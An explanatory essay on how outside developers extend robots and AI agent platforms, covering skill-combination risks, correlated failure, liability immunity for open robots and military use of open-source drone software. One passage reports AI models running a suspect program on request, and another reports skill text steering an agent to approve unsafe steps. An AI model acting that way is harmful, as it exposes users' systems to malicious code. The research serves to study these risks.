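# Third-party development on general-purpose robots and AI platforms, and its effect on misuse and tail risk

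## How outside developers change what a platform can do and what can go wrong

A robot vacuum cleaner has one job. Its maker writes the software, decides what the machine does, and can test it against a fairly short list of situations, such as stairs, cables, pets and closed doors. Some robots and most large AI models are different because outside developers can write software that gives them new uses. The same walking robot can inspect pipes for one customer and patrol a car park for another. The same language model can be used in a tutoring program, a legal assistant or a fraud. As a result, nobody, including the company that built the system, has a complete list of its uses.

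A platform is a robot or AI system that people other than its maker can build and run applications on. The platform owner is the company or project that makes the platform and sets the terms for building on it. A third-party developer is any other person or firm that builds applications for it. An application, or app, is software, a packaged behaviour or a set of instructions that gives the platform a new use. Applications for AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as opening files or sending messages) are usually called skills, and most are a text file of instructions with optional scripts. Some applications run on the robot itself, while others use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a system that the owner runs.

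In *Open Robotics*, the legal scholar Calo (2011) calls a robot open to the extent that it has no set function, accepts outside software and has modular hardware. He doubts that any robot is entirely open or entirely closed. A platform's owner may accept any outside software, only software it has approved, or none. Owners also change how open their platforms are. In *Will Robots Be 'Generative'?*, Calo recounts that iRobot released a separate machine just for experiments, the Create, because so many people were tinkering with its Roomba vacuum cleaner.

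### Generativity

Another legal scholar, Jonathan Zittrain, coined the term generativity for what this kind of openness makes possible. Zittrain (2008), in *Chapter 4*, of his book *The Future of the Internet*, defines it as a system's "capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". His main examples are the personal computer and the internet, whose designers left them incomplete on purpose so that others could decide what to do with them. He names five qualities that make a system generative:

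- Leverage is how much the system eases a difficult job. A computer's operating system takes care of many chores that the author of a program would otherwise face. A robot that can already balance and avoid obstacles does the same for someone who only wants it to open a door.
- Adaptability is how easily people can modify the system to widen its range of uses, above all uses that nobody foresaw. Zittrain treats it as a spectrum. An aeroplane can carry passengers, dust crops or drop bombs, but one can still count its kinds of use on two hands.
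- Ease of mastery is how readily many different people can learn to adopt and adapt the technology. Paper scores well here and aeroplanes badly. AI agents score well too, since a developer can write a skill in ordinary language.
- Accessibility is how easily people can get hold of the technology and of the tools and information needed to master it. High prices, regulation and secrecy all reduce it.
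- Transferability is how easily one person's change reaches others, including people with no skill of their own. A program written in one place can spread to tens of millions of computers in moments, whereas someone who invents a gadget with an electronics kit has to rewire every other kit by hand.

All five serve harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Zittrain illustrates leverage by noting that a little effort can produce a file-sharing program or a virus a few lines long. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) had earlier argued that as long as an operating system lets people run third-party code, they can run malicious code and endanger other people's work along with their own. Of the five, transferability probably matters most for tail risk, meaning a small probability of very large harm, because it can spread one person's mistake or malicious code to a great many machines at once.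 Zittrain thinks single-purpose appliances can be safer than generative tools because their designers have often anticipated both the uses and the abuses.

*Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008), from the Internet Governance Project, objects that generativity is too ill-defined to guide policy and that Zittrain sometimes treats it as an intrinsic property of a tool. That seems a fair objection to scoring platforms and regulating them by the score. It matters less if the five qualities serve as a checklist, since one can find out whether an owner screens code, what the robot costs and how many machines an update reaches. But the checklist omits physical harm, which matters for robots because, as Calo stresses, they can injure people and damage property directly, and ordinary computers cannot.

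### Four routes to harm

An outside application can lead to harm in four ways, and a measure that stops one often does nothing about another.

The developer may be malicious. Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021), in *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*, studied the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of core libraries and shared packages that many research and commercial robots use. ROS then held about 3,100 packages. Developers asked a maintainer to add new ones, but nobody checked the submitted code for security. Xu and colleagues uploaded malicious functions, built robot apps that used them, and compromised a physical Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. The experiment showed that the attack was feasible in 2021, but not that anyone had used it against a real owner.

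The developer may instead be careless. In a public database of robot flaws, Xu and colleagues found 834 bugs and 17 vulnerabilities in software on the same platform, including missing authentication checks. Developers had left most of them unfixed. An attacker can exploit such a bug about as well as a backdoor he planted himself.

A user may also misuse an application that has nothing wrong with it. An app that makes a robot follow a person can be used to carry that person's shopping or to stalk them. Inspecting the code will not reveal this dual-use problem, because the harm depends on what the user intends.

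Finally, two sound applications may conflict. Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, tested 90 apps from the public repository of SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform, pair by pair. One app, SwitchChangesMode, changes the mode of the home when a certain switch goes on or off. Another, MakeItSo, restores a saved set of switches, thermostats and door locks whenever the home enters a given mode. With both installed, flipping a switch can unlock a door. A third app, CurlingIron, turns on power outlets when a sensor detects motion. With all three, motion can unlock the door, and a burglar who can fool the sensor can walk in. Each app does what its description promises. (The test assumed that two apps controlled the same device whenever they used the same type of device, so it identifies conflicts that could arise, not conflicts in actual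 homes.)

AI agents have the same problem, and Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They took 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and worked out what each could do, such as read files, send data over the network or start other programs. They then defined ten dangerous combinations, such as reading files and sending data out, which together would let an agent leak private documents. On their own, 651 of the skills contained none of the ten. An automatic scan of the 211,575 pairs these skills form flagged 22.25% as dangerous when both skills are installed. After a human audit of 200 flags, Wang and colleagues estimated that only about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, which, on a further assumption, comes to roughly 4% of all pairs. They also assumed the worst case, in which an agent can use every installed skill in one session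 with no barriers between them.

The combination of skills determines which actions an agent can take, but whether it takes a harmful one depends largely on the underlying model. When directly asked to download and run a suspect program, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did both in 36 of 39 trials and only downloaded it in the other three. Opus 4.7 stopped at the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, compliance was highest with no skills installed. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes a subtler conflict, in which advisory or audit-like text from one skill makes an agent more likely to approve an unsafe step later.

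The four routes can overlap. Chi and colleagues point out that an attacker can write an app that looks harmless and passes review but does damage when combined with apps already in the home.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each application on a platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever enabling some serious harm, independently of all the others. The chance that at least one of *n* applications does so is

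1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

This is about 0.1% with ten applications, 9.5% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000. The individual applications are no more dangerous on a large platform than on a small one, but the large platform's owner should expect trouble, while the small platform's owner probably should not.

The 63% figure assumes that the applications' risks are independent, which is a strong assumption. If all 10,000 applications use the same software library and a flaw in it is the only possible source of harm, then either all of them are dangerous or none is. The chance of at least one harm falls to 1 in 10,000, but if the flaw exists, it affects every application. If the risks tend to exclude one another, the chance rises above 63%. Malicious developers are not independent either, since others will copy a trick that gets past an owner's checks.

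*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether AI systems that share components produce more uniform outcomes, in particular whether the same people get bad results from all of them. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing an underlying model did so only sometimes, depending on how developers had adapted it. Two applications built on one AI model may therefore fail separately, but an owner would be unwise to count on it.

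The calculation also leaves out conflicts between applications. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form almost 50 million. Each user installs only a small fraction of these pairs, but the number of combinations that some user might install grows much faster than the number of applications.

A second example shows how a shared application can make robots fail together. In one fleet of 10,000 robots, each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. In another fleet of the same size, every robot runs the same application, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day and disables the whole fleet when it does.

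| | Independent failures | One shared application |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robot failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | about 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail in a day | 1 in 10^40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The average number of failures is the same in both cases. If the robots fail independently, a repair service that can handle five a day will almost always keep up. If they fail through the shared application, the service has nothing to do for about 27 years on average, and then faces 10,000 failures at once. This is correlated failure, in which many devices or accounts fail together because they share a flawed or malicious component.

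Researchers call a related worry algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on a single algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, recall the analogy with farming, where an unexpected shock can severely harm a single crop, and show that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture, but finds that variety has an informational advantage if the single algorithm is only as good as each of the alternatives. That condition seems important for robots too. If the shared application were ten times as reliable as whatever each owner would otherwise have used, expected failures would fall by nine tenths, and the day on which everything fails would come roughly once in 270 years. Whether the shared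 application is the better choice depends on how bad that day would be.

A platform closed to outside developers can still have correlated failures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He extracted the security token that proved he owned his machine, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, with access to their cameras and microphones. He reported the flaw, and DJI issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). The Romo is a single-purpose appliance, and the component its owners shared was DJI's own server system. Outside developers add more shared components. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI-powered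 robots, gives the example of a tampered ROS security package that steals credentials, letting an attacker send a robot false commands that appear genuine.

### Three points of intervention

Before publication, a platform owner can vet an application or its developer. While the application runs, the owner or the robot's operator can limit what it can access, monitor it and shut it off. After harm occurs, the owner can withdraw the application and ban the developer, and courts and regulators can impose damages, fines or recalls.

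Vetting works best against malicious and careless developers, because the fault lies in what they submit. It cannot detect a user's intentions, and it handles conflicts between applications badly because a reviewer looking at one application does not know what else the user will install. Chi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both propose an additional check at installation that compares the new application with those already present. Xu and colleagues built RTron, a system that maps how a robot's functions affect one another and enforces safety rules between them while the robot operates. They report that it caught every risk in 110 robot apps, counting only the three types of risk they had defined. Zittrain suggested a computer with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode, where new code would run only in the experimental mode. Controls on a running application are also the main way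 to stop a user's misuse before it does damage, but they usually require the owner to watch what users do.

Measures taken after harm work mostly by deterrence and correction, so they are most effective against small, frequent harms and least effective against tail risks, where the first occurrence may be the disaster. It is also unclear whom a court should hold responsible. Calo would shield the makers of open robots from lawsuits over what consumers do with them.

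This arithmetic doesn't show how much opening a platform to outside developers raises misuse and tail risk in practice, or whether releasing the platform to the public early teaches people enough to offset the added risk. The shared application in the example above would have about a 90% chance of running for three years without a failure, and its owner could easily mistake that record for proof of safety.

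## Sony's robot dog, the PR2 and the proposal to shield open robots from lawsuits

Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog about the size of a chihuahua, in 1999. The dog walked, chased a pink ball and developed a personality that depended partly on how its owner treated it. Its programs came from Sony and cost about $150 each. By November 2001 Sony had sold more than 100,000 dogs, and their price had fallen from $2,500 to about $850, according to Kageyama's *Pet Robot Owners Mad at Sony*.

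Some owners wanted the dog to do more. A hacker who called himself AiboPet broke the encryption on Sony's software and wrote programs that made the dogs dance, speak, obey wireless commands and send video from their cameras. He gave the programs away on a website, AiboHack. Scientific American's *Teaching Robot Dogs New Tricks* reports that he earned nothing from them, that he never published the encryption code, and that the programs worked only with Sony's hardware and software. One owner wrote that they would not have bought an AIBO without AiboPet's help.

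### The letter to AiboPet

On 26 October 2001, Sony's American robot division sent AiboPet a letter telling him to remove all software based on its code. The South China Morning Post's *Sony finds itself in dog house over Aibo site ban* quotes from the letter. Sony accused him of breaching copyright and the user licence by copying and distributing its programs, and of publishing information that could help people get round its copy protection. Sony based the second accusation on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that makes it illegal to break the encryption on copyrighted works.

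AiboPet complied but complained. *Sony Dogs Aibo Enthusiast's Site* (Wilson and Pham, 2001) reported that hundreds of owners vowed to stop buying any Sony products. By 23 November Sony had agreed to let him put most of the programs back, in return for the right to adapt and sell his work. *Challenging Innovations*, a set of USENIX lecture slides, attributes Sony's retreat to bad publicity. AiboPet told The American Prospect that Sony had already built into newer models a version of one of his programs, which let the dog take photographs.

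The letter, as the press quoted it, was about copyright, although a program that transmits video from inside a home could obviously be misused. Sony also had software sales to protect, since it charged $500 for its own tool for customising the dog. Lego let similar hackers extend its Mindstorms robot kits, provided they kept Lego's trademarks out of their programs' names. A platform owner's power to shut out developers is useful for safety, but Sony seems to have used it here for commercial reasons.

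In the spring of 2002 Sony announced a free programming kit, OPEN-R, for noncommercial use, and a website where owners could exchange programs. Neowin's *Sony Loosens Leash on AIBO Robot Dog* calls this an about-face. *What is OPEN-R?* explains that owners could swap a leg or head module and load their own software from a memory stick. Universities adopted the kit, and teams used AIBOs in the RoboCup robot football tournament until 2008.

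On 26 January 2006 Sony announced that it would stop making AIBO by March. It had sold more than 150,000, according to *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Sony Is Pulling the Plug on Its 4-Legged Robot* (2006) attributes the decision to cost-cutting at a company that wanted to concentrate on its main electronics business. That seems a safer explanation than Calo's suggestion that Sony "arguably never recovered" from the owners' backlash. The sales figures fit Calo's suggestion to some extent, with over 100,000 dogs sold in the first two and a half years and only about 50,000 in the next four. But expensive toys also lose their novelty, and most of the slow years came after Sony had given way to the owners.

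Sony brought the dog back in 2018 and later gave outside developers a web API. They can use it to program new actions but not to change the dog's emotions, character or mood, according to The Robot Report. In July 2026 Sony said it would stop selling the dog in Japan once stocks ran out but keep selling it in the United States (Kyodo News, *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan*, 2026).

### The PR2 and ROS

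Willow Garage, a Silicon Valley start-up, invited outside code from the beginning. Its Personal Robot 2 (PR2) ran ROS, whose source code anyone could read and change. Developers could move a program from the PR2 to other robots that ran ROS. In May 2010 the company announced that it was giving 11 PR2s, together worth over $4 million, to research groups. It hoped that someone would write the application that made people want a robot. Willow Garage's staff programmed a PR2 to fetch beer from the office refrigerator, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got one to fold towels and later to pair socks.

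The PR2 cost more than $360,000, too much for most hobbyists, and Willow Garage chose who would receive the free robots from written proposals. The giveaway shows that an open robot can quickly gain uses its maker did not program. It shows very little about misuse, because the recipients were a few expert groups working in laboratories, with little reason to misuse the machines. Willow Garage had also given up much of the control that Sony used against AiboPet, because a company that publishes its code for others to change can't easily withdraw what they make with it.

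### Why open robots might need legal protection

Calo bases his case for open robots on the history of the personal computer. People bought early PCs as much for what the machines might do as for what they already did. Each new use attracted buyers, and more buyers attracted more programmers. He expects the same of robots with no set function. If a robot doesn't accept outside software, its maker has to invent every use itself. If the maker approves applications one by one, as Apple does, it may block those that compete with its own. Modular hardware lets an owner fit a better gripper without replacing the whole robot, which makes buying early less risky. He adds that developers need common standards so that one program or part works on several platforms.

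PC makers also had a legal advantage. American courts decided early on that a customer whose computer fails and loses data can usually recover only what the sales contract allows, a rule known as the economic loss doctrine. They also upheld contracts in which software companies disclaimed nearly all responsibility. As Calo puts it, nobody can sue Microsoft or Dell because Word froze and a term paper disappeared.

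The doctrine does not apply when a product causes physical injury. Courts have allowed suits over a faulty navigational chart that contributed to a plane crash that killed three people, and patients sued over the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software errors harmed them. Each product had one job, so there was little doubt about what it should have done. An open robot has a PC's variety of uses but can also hurt someone, and Calo sees several difficulties for its maker in court.

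A manufacturer is generally liable only for harms it could have foreseen. The maker of an open robot cannot foresee every application, but this may not protect it from liability, because courts often ask only whether the general type of accident was foreseeable, and some states make the manufacturer prove that it was not.

The cause of an accident may also be very hard to establish. The fault could lie in the hardware, the operating system, one of several applications or the way they interact, and an open-source program may have dozens of authors. Makers can usually argue that the owner misused or altered the product. When some owners dressed a Roomba as a frog and sent it across a road, in imitation of the video game Frogger, iRobot could have called any resulting accident misuse. The maker of an open robot can hardly use either defence, because it sold the robot for people to alter.

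Calo also expects the first buyers to include elderly and disabled people, who make sympathetic plaintiffs, and the platform owner is likely to be the defendant with money. He concludes that one or a few prominent cases could lead nearly every serious company to build closed robots.

This forecast is plausible, but in 2011 it was untested because no court had yet decided a case in which an open robot injured someone. The two histories above do not support it either, since Sony restricted AIBO over copyright and Willow Garage opened the PR2 while the legal risk was unresolved.

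### What the immunity would cover

Calo proposes that Congress protect the makers and distributors of open robotic platforms. Neither the consumer nor any other injured party could sue them where the injury resulted from

- the use to which the consumer decided to put the robot, however tame or mundane,
- outside software that the consumer decided to run on it (he writes "nonproprietary", but his argument also covers outside programs that a company owns and sells), or
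- the consumer's decision to alter the robot physically by adding or changing hardware.

The protection would also cover unlawful uses. If someone programmed a robot to attack intruders, as people once rigged shotguns to doors, no one could sue the manufacturer merely because the robot could be programmed that way.

An injured person could still sue the manufacturer if the robot was running the manufacturer's own software on unmodified hardware, or if they could show that negligent platform design caused all of the damage. Calo describes this as a presumption against suit unless the plaintiff shows that the problem clearly related to the platform's design. Developers would get no immunity, because someone who writes a program for a particular purpose can better anticipate how people will use it. Calo would also revisit the manufacturers' immunity if personal robots became common.

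The proposal's terms can conflict. Suppose an owner uses an unmodified robot, with the maker's software, to carry a pan of soup, and the soup scalds a guest. One term makes the maker immune because the owner chose the use, but another lets the guest sue because the maker supplied both the software and the hardware. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the plaintiff must prove that bad design caused all of the damage or only that the problem was clearly related to design. Calo expected litigation over borderline cases and left the exact limits to later work, but many ordinary accidents would be borderline.

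In his example, a consumer runs third-party "yard work" software that makes a robot break a neighbour's fence. Under his proposal, neither the consumer nor the neighbour could sue the robot's manufacturer. The neighbour could still sue the consumer or the software's developer, and the result would depend on what went wrong.

If the program made the robot drive straight through the fence, the developer is the natural defendant. If the robot's sensors missed a fence that any competent design would have detected, the neighbour may still be able to sue the manufacturer, but has to prove the defect, probably with data that the manufacturer holds. The hardest case is one in which the developer assumed that the robot would stop at obstacles by itself, and the manufacturer assumed that each application would control when it stopped. Bad design then caused only part of the damage. Under the stricter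 wording, the neighbour gets nothing from the manufacturer, and the developer may be an anonymous hobbyist with no money.

Calo compares the immunity to contributory negligence, an old rule that barred people from recovering damages if they had helped to cause their own injury. The comparison works for the consumer, who chose the software, but not for the neighbour whose fence was damaged, because the neighbour did nothing to cause the damage.

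### Guns and websites

One of Calo's two precedents is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields gun makers from suits over harm that other people cause by criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun that worked as designed. Congress acted because even suits that were likely to fail cost money to defend, and so threatened the industry. Calo fears that lawsuits could threaten the robotics industry in the same way.

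The gun law is a reasonable model for the owner who turns a robot into a trap, but a poor one for the broken fence, where no one committed a crime and the robot may not have worked as designed. An immunity that covers accidents during ordinary use is considerably broader than the one gun makers received. A later proposal, the Ethical Robot License, would use contract terms to restrict harmful uses.

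Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 seems the closer precedent, because a website, like an open robot, depends on what outsiders add to it. Under Section 230, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it after a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for defamation on its bulletin boards. Calo says the law arguably made the contemporary internet possible. But a bad robot application does its damage through motors and arms that the platform owner designed. The owner can limit their force whatever the application commands, while a website has no comparable control over the harm a defamatory post does.

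Section 230 also protects companies that already know about a problem. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held AOL immune even though the plaintiff alleged that it had unreasonably delayed removing defamatory messages. A robot manufacturer might similarly learn that an application in its store makes robots hit people, and leave it there. Calo's proposal, as worded, would apparently make the manufacturer immune, because the injury results from outside software.

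US copyright law offers a better model. It protects websites from liability for material that users upload, but only if they have a procedure for removing infringing material. Calo mentions this narrower protection but doesn't include a similar condition in his own proposal. If the immunity applied only to owners who withdrew dangerous applications once they knew of them, it would remove much of the legal uncertainty he worries about and still give owners a reason to act.

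### Would manufacturers build less safe robots?

One objection is that a company will spend less on preventing accidents if it doesn't pay for them. How much less depends on how often injured people could overcome the presumption against suit. Suppose that a device to stop a robot's arm when it touches a person costs $10 per robot. Without the device, each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 injury while running outside software, so the expected harm is $50. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The manufacturer should therefore fit the $10 device, and it will do so if it expects to pay for every injury.

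Under the immunity, the manufacturer expects to pay only when the injured person can prove the platform's design was at fault. If that happens in one case out of ten, the expected cost of leaving out the device is $5, less than the $10 it would cost to fit. The manufacturer saves money by leaving it out whenever fewer than one injured person in five would win.

Because of this objection, Calo rejects blanket immunity of the sort he thinks Congress gave makers of small aircraft in 1994. He replies that companies could still be sued for negligent platform design, and that regulation, customers, public embarrassment and conscience would also push them towards safety. He notes that scholars disagree about how much product liability improves safety. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that it does much for widely sold products, while John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky dispute their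 evidence.

He also borrows an argument from writing about internet providers. A platform owner gets only a small part of the benefit from what users do, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it will forbid too much. A manufacturer might rule out a thousand useful applications to avoid one lawsuit. This is a good reason to limit liability for uses that nobody could make safe without severely restricting what the robot can do, but a much weaker reason to limit it when the manufacturer left out a $10 part. The proposal does not distinguish between these cases very well.

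### Insurance and correlated failure

If manufacturers are immune, and developers may disclaim responsibility by contract, robot owners could bear the costs, and many could not pay. Calo therefore suggests encouraging or requiring owners to carry insurance. The premium would depend on how much harm the robot could cause, given its mobility, strength, autonomy and control over its surroundings. It would also depend on the robot's intended use, whether children or pets are present, and how likely it is to meet strangers. A robot that patrols a car park would need far more cover than a small toy.

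He admits that open robots keep changing. An owner could insure a harmless machine cheaply and then add a dangerous attachment or program without telling the insurer. He argues that the system need not be perfect, because the home robots then on sale generally lacked "the capacity for devastation". His examples are a Rovio, which weighed about five pounds, and a Roomba, at just over eight. This argument is reasonable for one small robot at a time, but it does not address correlated failure.

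If each failure costs $10,000, the two fleets of 10,000 robots from the previous section each have an expected cost of $3.65 million a year, or $365 per robot, but the insurer's position is very different in each case.

| | Independent failures | One shared application |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $3.65 million | $3.65 million |
| A typical year | $3.1 to $4.2 million | nothing |
| Chance of a day with $100 million in claims | practically zero | about 3.6% a year |

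If the robots fail independently, an insurer can charge each owner a little over $365 and keep a modest reserve. If they all run the same application, the insurer will probably collect premiums for years without paying a claim, and then owe about 27 years of premiums for claims from a single day. A large insurer could cover this by holding enough capital or buying insurance of its own. A small insurer that based its reserves on past claims would go bankrupt, and the victims would go unpaid.

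Owner insurance could therefore cover a correlated failure, but not if insurers set premiums using only the factors listed above. Two equally strong robots doing the same work in similar houses would get the same premium, even if one ran a rare program and the other ran the same program as 10,000 others. An insurer would need to know what software each robot runs and how many other customers' robots run the same software. The platform owner is more likely to have that information, and it may be able to withdraw the application or send out a fix. Under the immunity, it would have less financial reason to do so.

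### After 2011

Calo repeats the main idea in *The Need to Be Open*, an opinion article from about 2013 that calls for "a kind of Section 230 immunity for robotics". He argues that if someone adds a chainsaw to iRobot's AVA, or downloads a bad application for Parrot's AR.Drone, and a person is injured, that person should not be able to sue iRobot or Parrot. He discloses in the article that he advises a business called Robot App Store. He also writes that Sony sued AIBO's hackers, but the press reports from 2001 and his own earlier article describe only a letter. Stanford CIS's *Regulate the Robots*, a short extract from a press article, similarly reports that he blames the application's developer or the user for mishaps.

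In his half of a later joint talk with Lesaege, *The Future of Robots is Open & Proof of Humanity*, Calo still expected liability to push robot makers towards closed systems. According to the summary of the talk, protection from liability for third-party misuse has never been available to "entities that can cause physical harm". That is an overstatement, since Calo modelled his own proposal on a law that protects gun makers. But it indicates that, as he saw it, Congress had not yet adopted his proposal for robots. The European Union has moved in a different direction, extending strict liability to software in its 2024 Product Liability Directive.

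## Consumer drones and open-source flight software

Small drones have a longer record of unplanned uses than any other general-purpose robot. Hobbyists built many of the early ones to race, film and experiment. Drones are now also used by rescue teams for searches and by armies and armed groups to kill. A new use often needs only a different attachment or a change to the software, much of which anyone is free to modify.

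A drone with several rotors needs constant small corrections to stay in the air. Its flight controller, a small onboard computer, reads the gyroscope and other sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor. Betaflight is a program for flight controllers, written mainly for racing and stunt flying, and nearly every controller on the market can run it. It descends from MultiWii, which used a gyroscope board from Nintendo's Wii game controller. Developers moved MultiWii to faster chips and called the result Baseflight, split Cleanflight off from Baseflight after a disagreement, and then split Betaflight off from Cleanflight to try out newer features, building on the existing code each time.

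ArduPilot is an autopilot that can control planes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines. It grew out of a hobbyists' website that Chris Anderson started in 2007, and its code has been public since November 2009, according to ArduPilot's own history. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* page counts 28,235 contributors to ten such open-source projects.

ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* page explains that the GNU General Public License lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. A company doesn't need the project's permission to sell drones that run the code, but it must tell customers that the software is open source and supply the code. ArduPilot's developers chose version 3 of the licence because it also guarantees that buyers can replace the software on their vehicles, so a drone can stay useful after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

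The developers could not add a ban on weapons and keep the licence open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) says that an open-source licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The rule on fields of use was meant to keep the software open to businesses, but it also prevents a licence from excluding arms makers.

In a code of conduct adopted in January 2018, ArduPilot's developers pledged not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the software (ArduPilot, 2018). The project can ban a contributor who breaks the pledge, but it has no control over someone who only downloads the code. In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member concedes that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the team can do little except refuse to help them.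 Another participant says they have always disliked the software's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because dropping a bomb accurately is the same problem.

### From the Islamic State to Ukraine

In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, calls this the group's first killing with a bomb-carrying drone. By the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day early that year when 70 drones were in the air within 24 hours and his side could respond only with small arms. The campaign then faded quickly, with seven sightings reported in September 2017. Rassler judges that it did not kill many people, although it frightened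 soldiers and civilians and briefly challenged American control of the air.

The group relied heavily on ordinary commercial drones. It bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. It made some of these purchases through businesses that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh, so those sellers would have seen orders from a company rather than a terrorist group.

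*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) records 1,122 armed drone attacks by violent non-state groups, in places as far apart as Mexico, Yemen and Myanmar. Most were in the Middle East and North Africa, and most were against military or other well-defended targets. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, concludes that most such groups use commercial or homemade drones.

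The war in Ukraine has involved far more drones. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, estimates that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. In 2025 its forces received 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which a pilot steers by live video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2025). That was almost 2.5 times the previous year's deliveries, according to the defence minister's figures reported by ArmyInform. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. A government at war has an incentive to publicize a high figure, but even 30% would be remarkable for a type of aircraft that hobbyists developed for racing.

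Ukrainian manufacturers widely use the open-source flight software Betaflight in attack drones, and in June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot, which is also open source, in a coordinated raid on Russian air bases. Anderson commented on the footage, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the raid destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, a wartime claim that is hard to check.

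### Military use and misuse

Whether the raid counts as misuse is debatable. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, point out that military use is not necessarily misuse. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), they make the narrower claim that work roboticists publish can acquire uses they never intended, with consequences for peace and security. One way to distinguish misuse from legitimate military use is to apply the laws of war, which allow a country defending itself to destroy bombers on an airfield but forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.

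A bulletin from the UN's human rights monitors, summarised in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*, documents drone pilots' attacks on civilians who were driving, cycling, walking or trying to evacuate. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that, by the monitors' count, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 from February 2022 to April 2025. Of these casualties, 89% were in territory that Ukraine controlled.

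Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 and 1,511 in the same months of 2025, according to The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). They killed more civilians in those six months than in the war's first three years. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that they killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026 alone, about 27% of all civilian casualties that month.

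These totals cover short-range drones in general. They don't show how many ran open-source software, or how many of the attacks would have happened without it. Both armies would surely have found some way to fly small drones, so the totals are an upper limit on the harm attributable to openness, and probably far above the actual figure.

### How openness leads to harm

Righetti and Boulanin describe several ways open robotics can lead to harm. Most directly, an army or armed group can use published code and designs instead of developing its own. Their examples are the Islamic State's use of open-source control software alongside commercial drones, and ROS-M, a military offshoot of the Robot Operating System. Shared packages can also contain bugs or malicious code. Unknown people tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program distributed with the Linux operating system. Righetti and Boulanin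 expect a newer danger from large AI models for controlling robots. A model that works on many kinds of robot is closer to "misuse-ready" because adapting it takes less engineering.

But openness alone is a poor guide to risk. A theoretical paper on swarms may be free to read, but building a swarm from it could still take years. Even an expert may be unable to use badly documented code. Betaflight, by contrast, is mature, well documented and compatible with almost any flight controller, so a newcomer can use it within a day or so. Risk also depends on the kind of robot. Someone could misuse open-source software for a surgical robot, but Righetti and Boulanin rate flight-control software as riskier, because it is more likely to be misused and because a machine that can travel can do harm on a larger scale.

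They suggest that developers rate the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3, and multiply the two. Their example of such a risk matrix gives these scores:

| Likelihood of misuse | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| High (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Risks with low scores may need no action or only basic controls. Medium scores call for reducing the risk, and high scores call for reducing it drastically or avoiding it altogether. A developer can also "transfer" a risk, for example by alerting a government.

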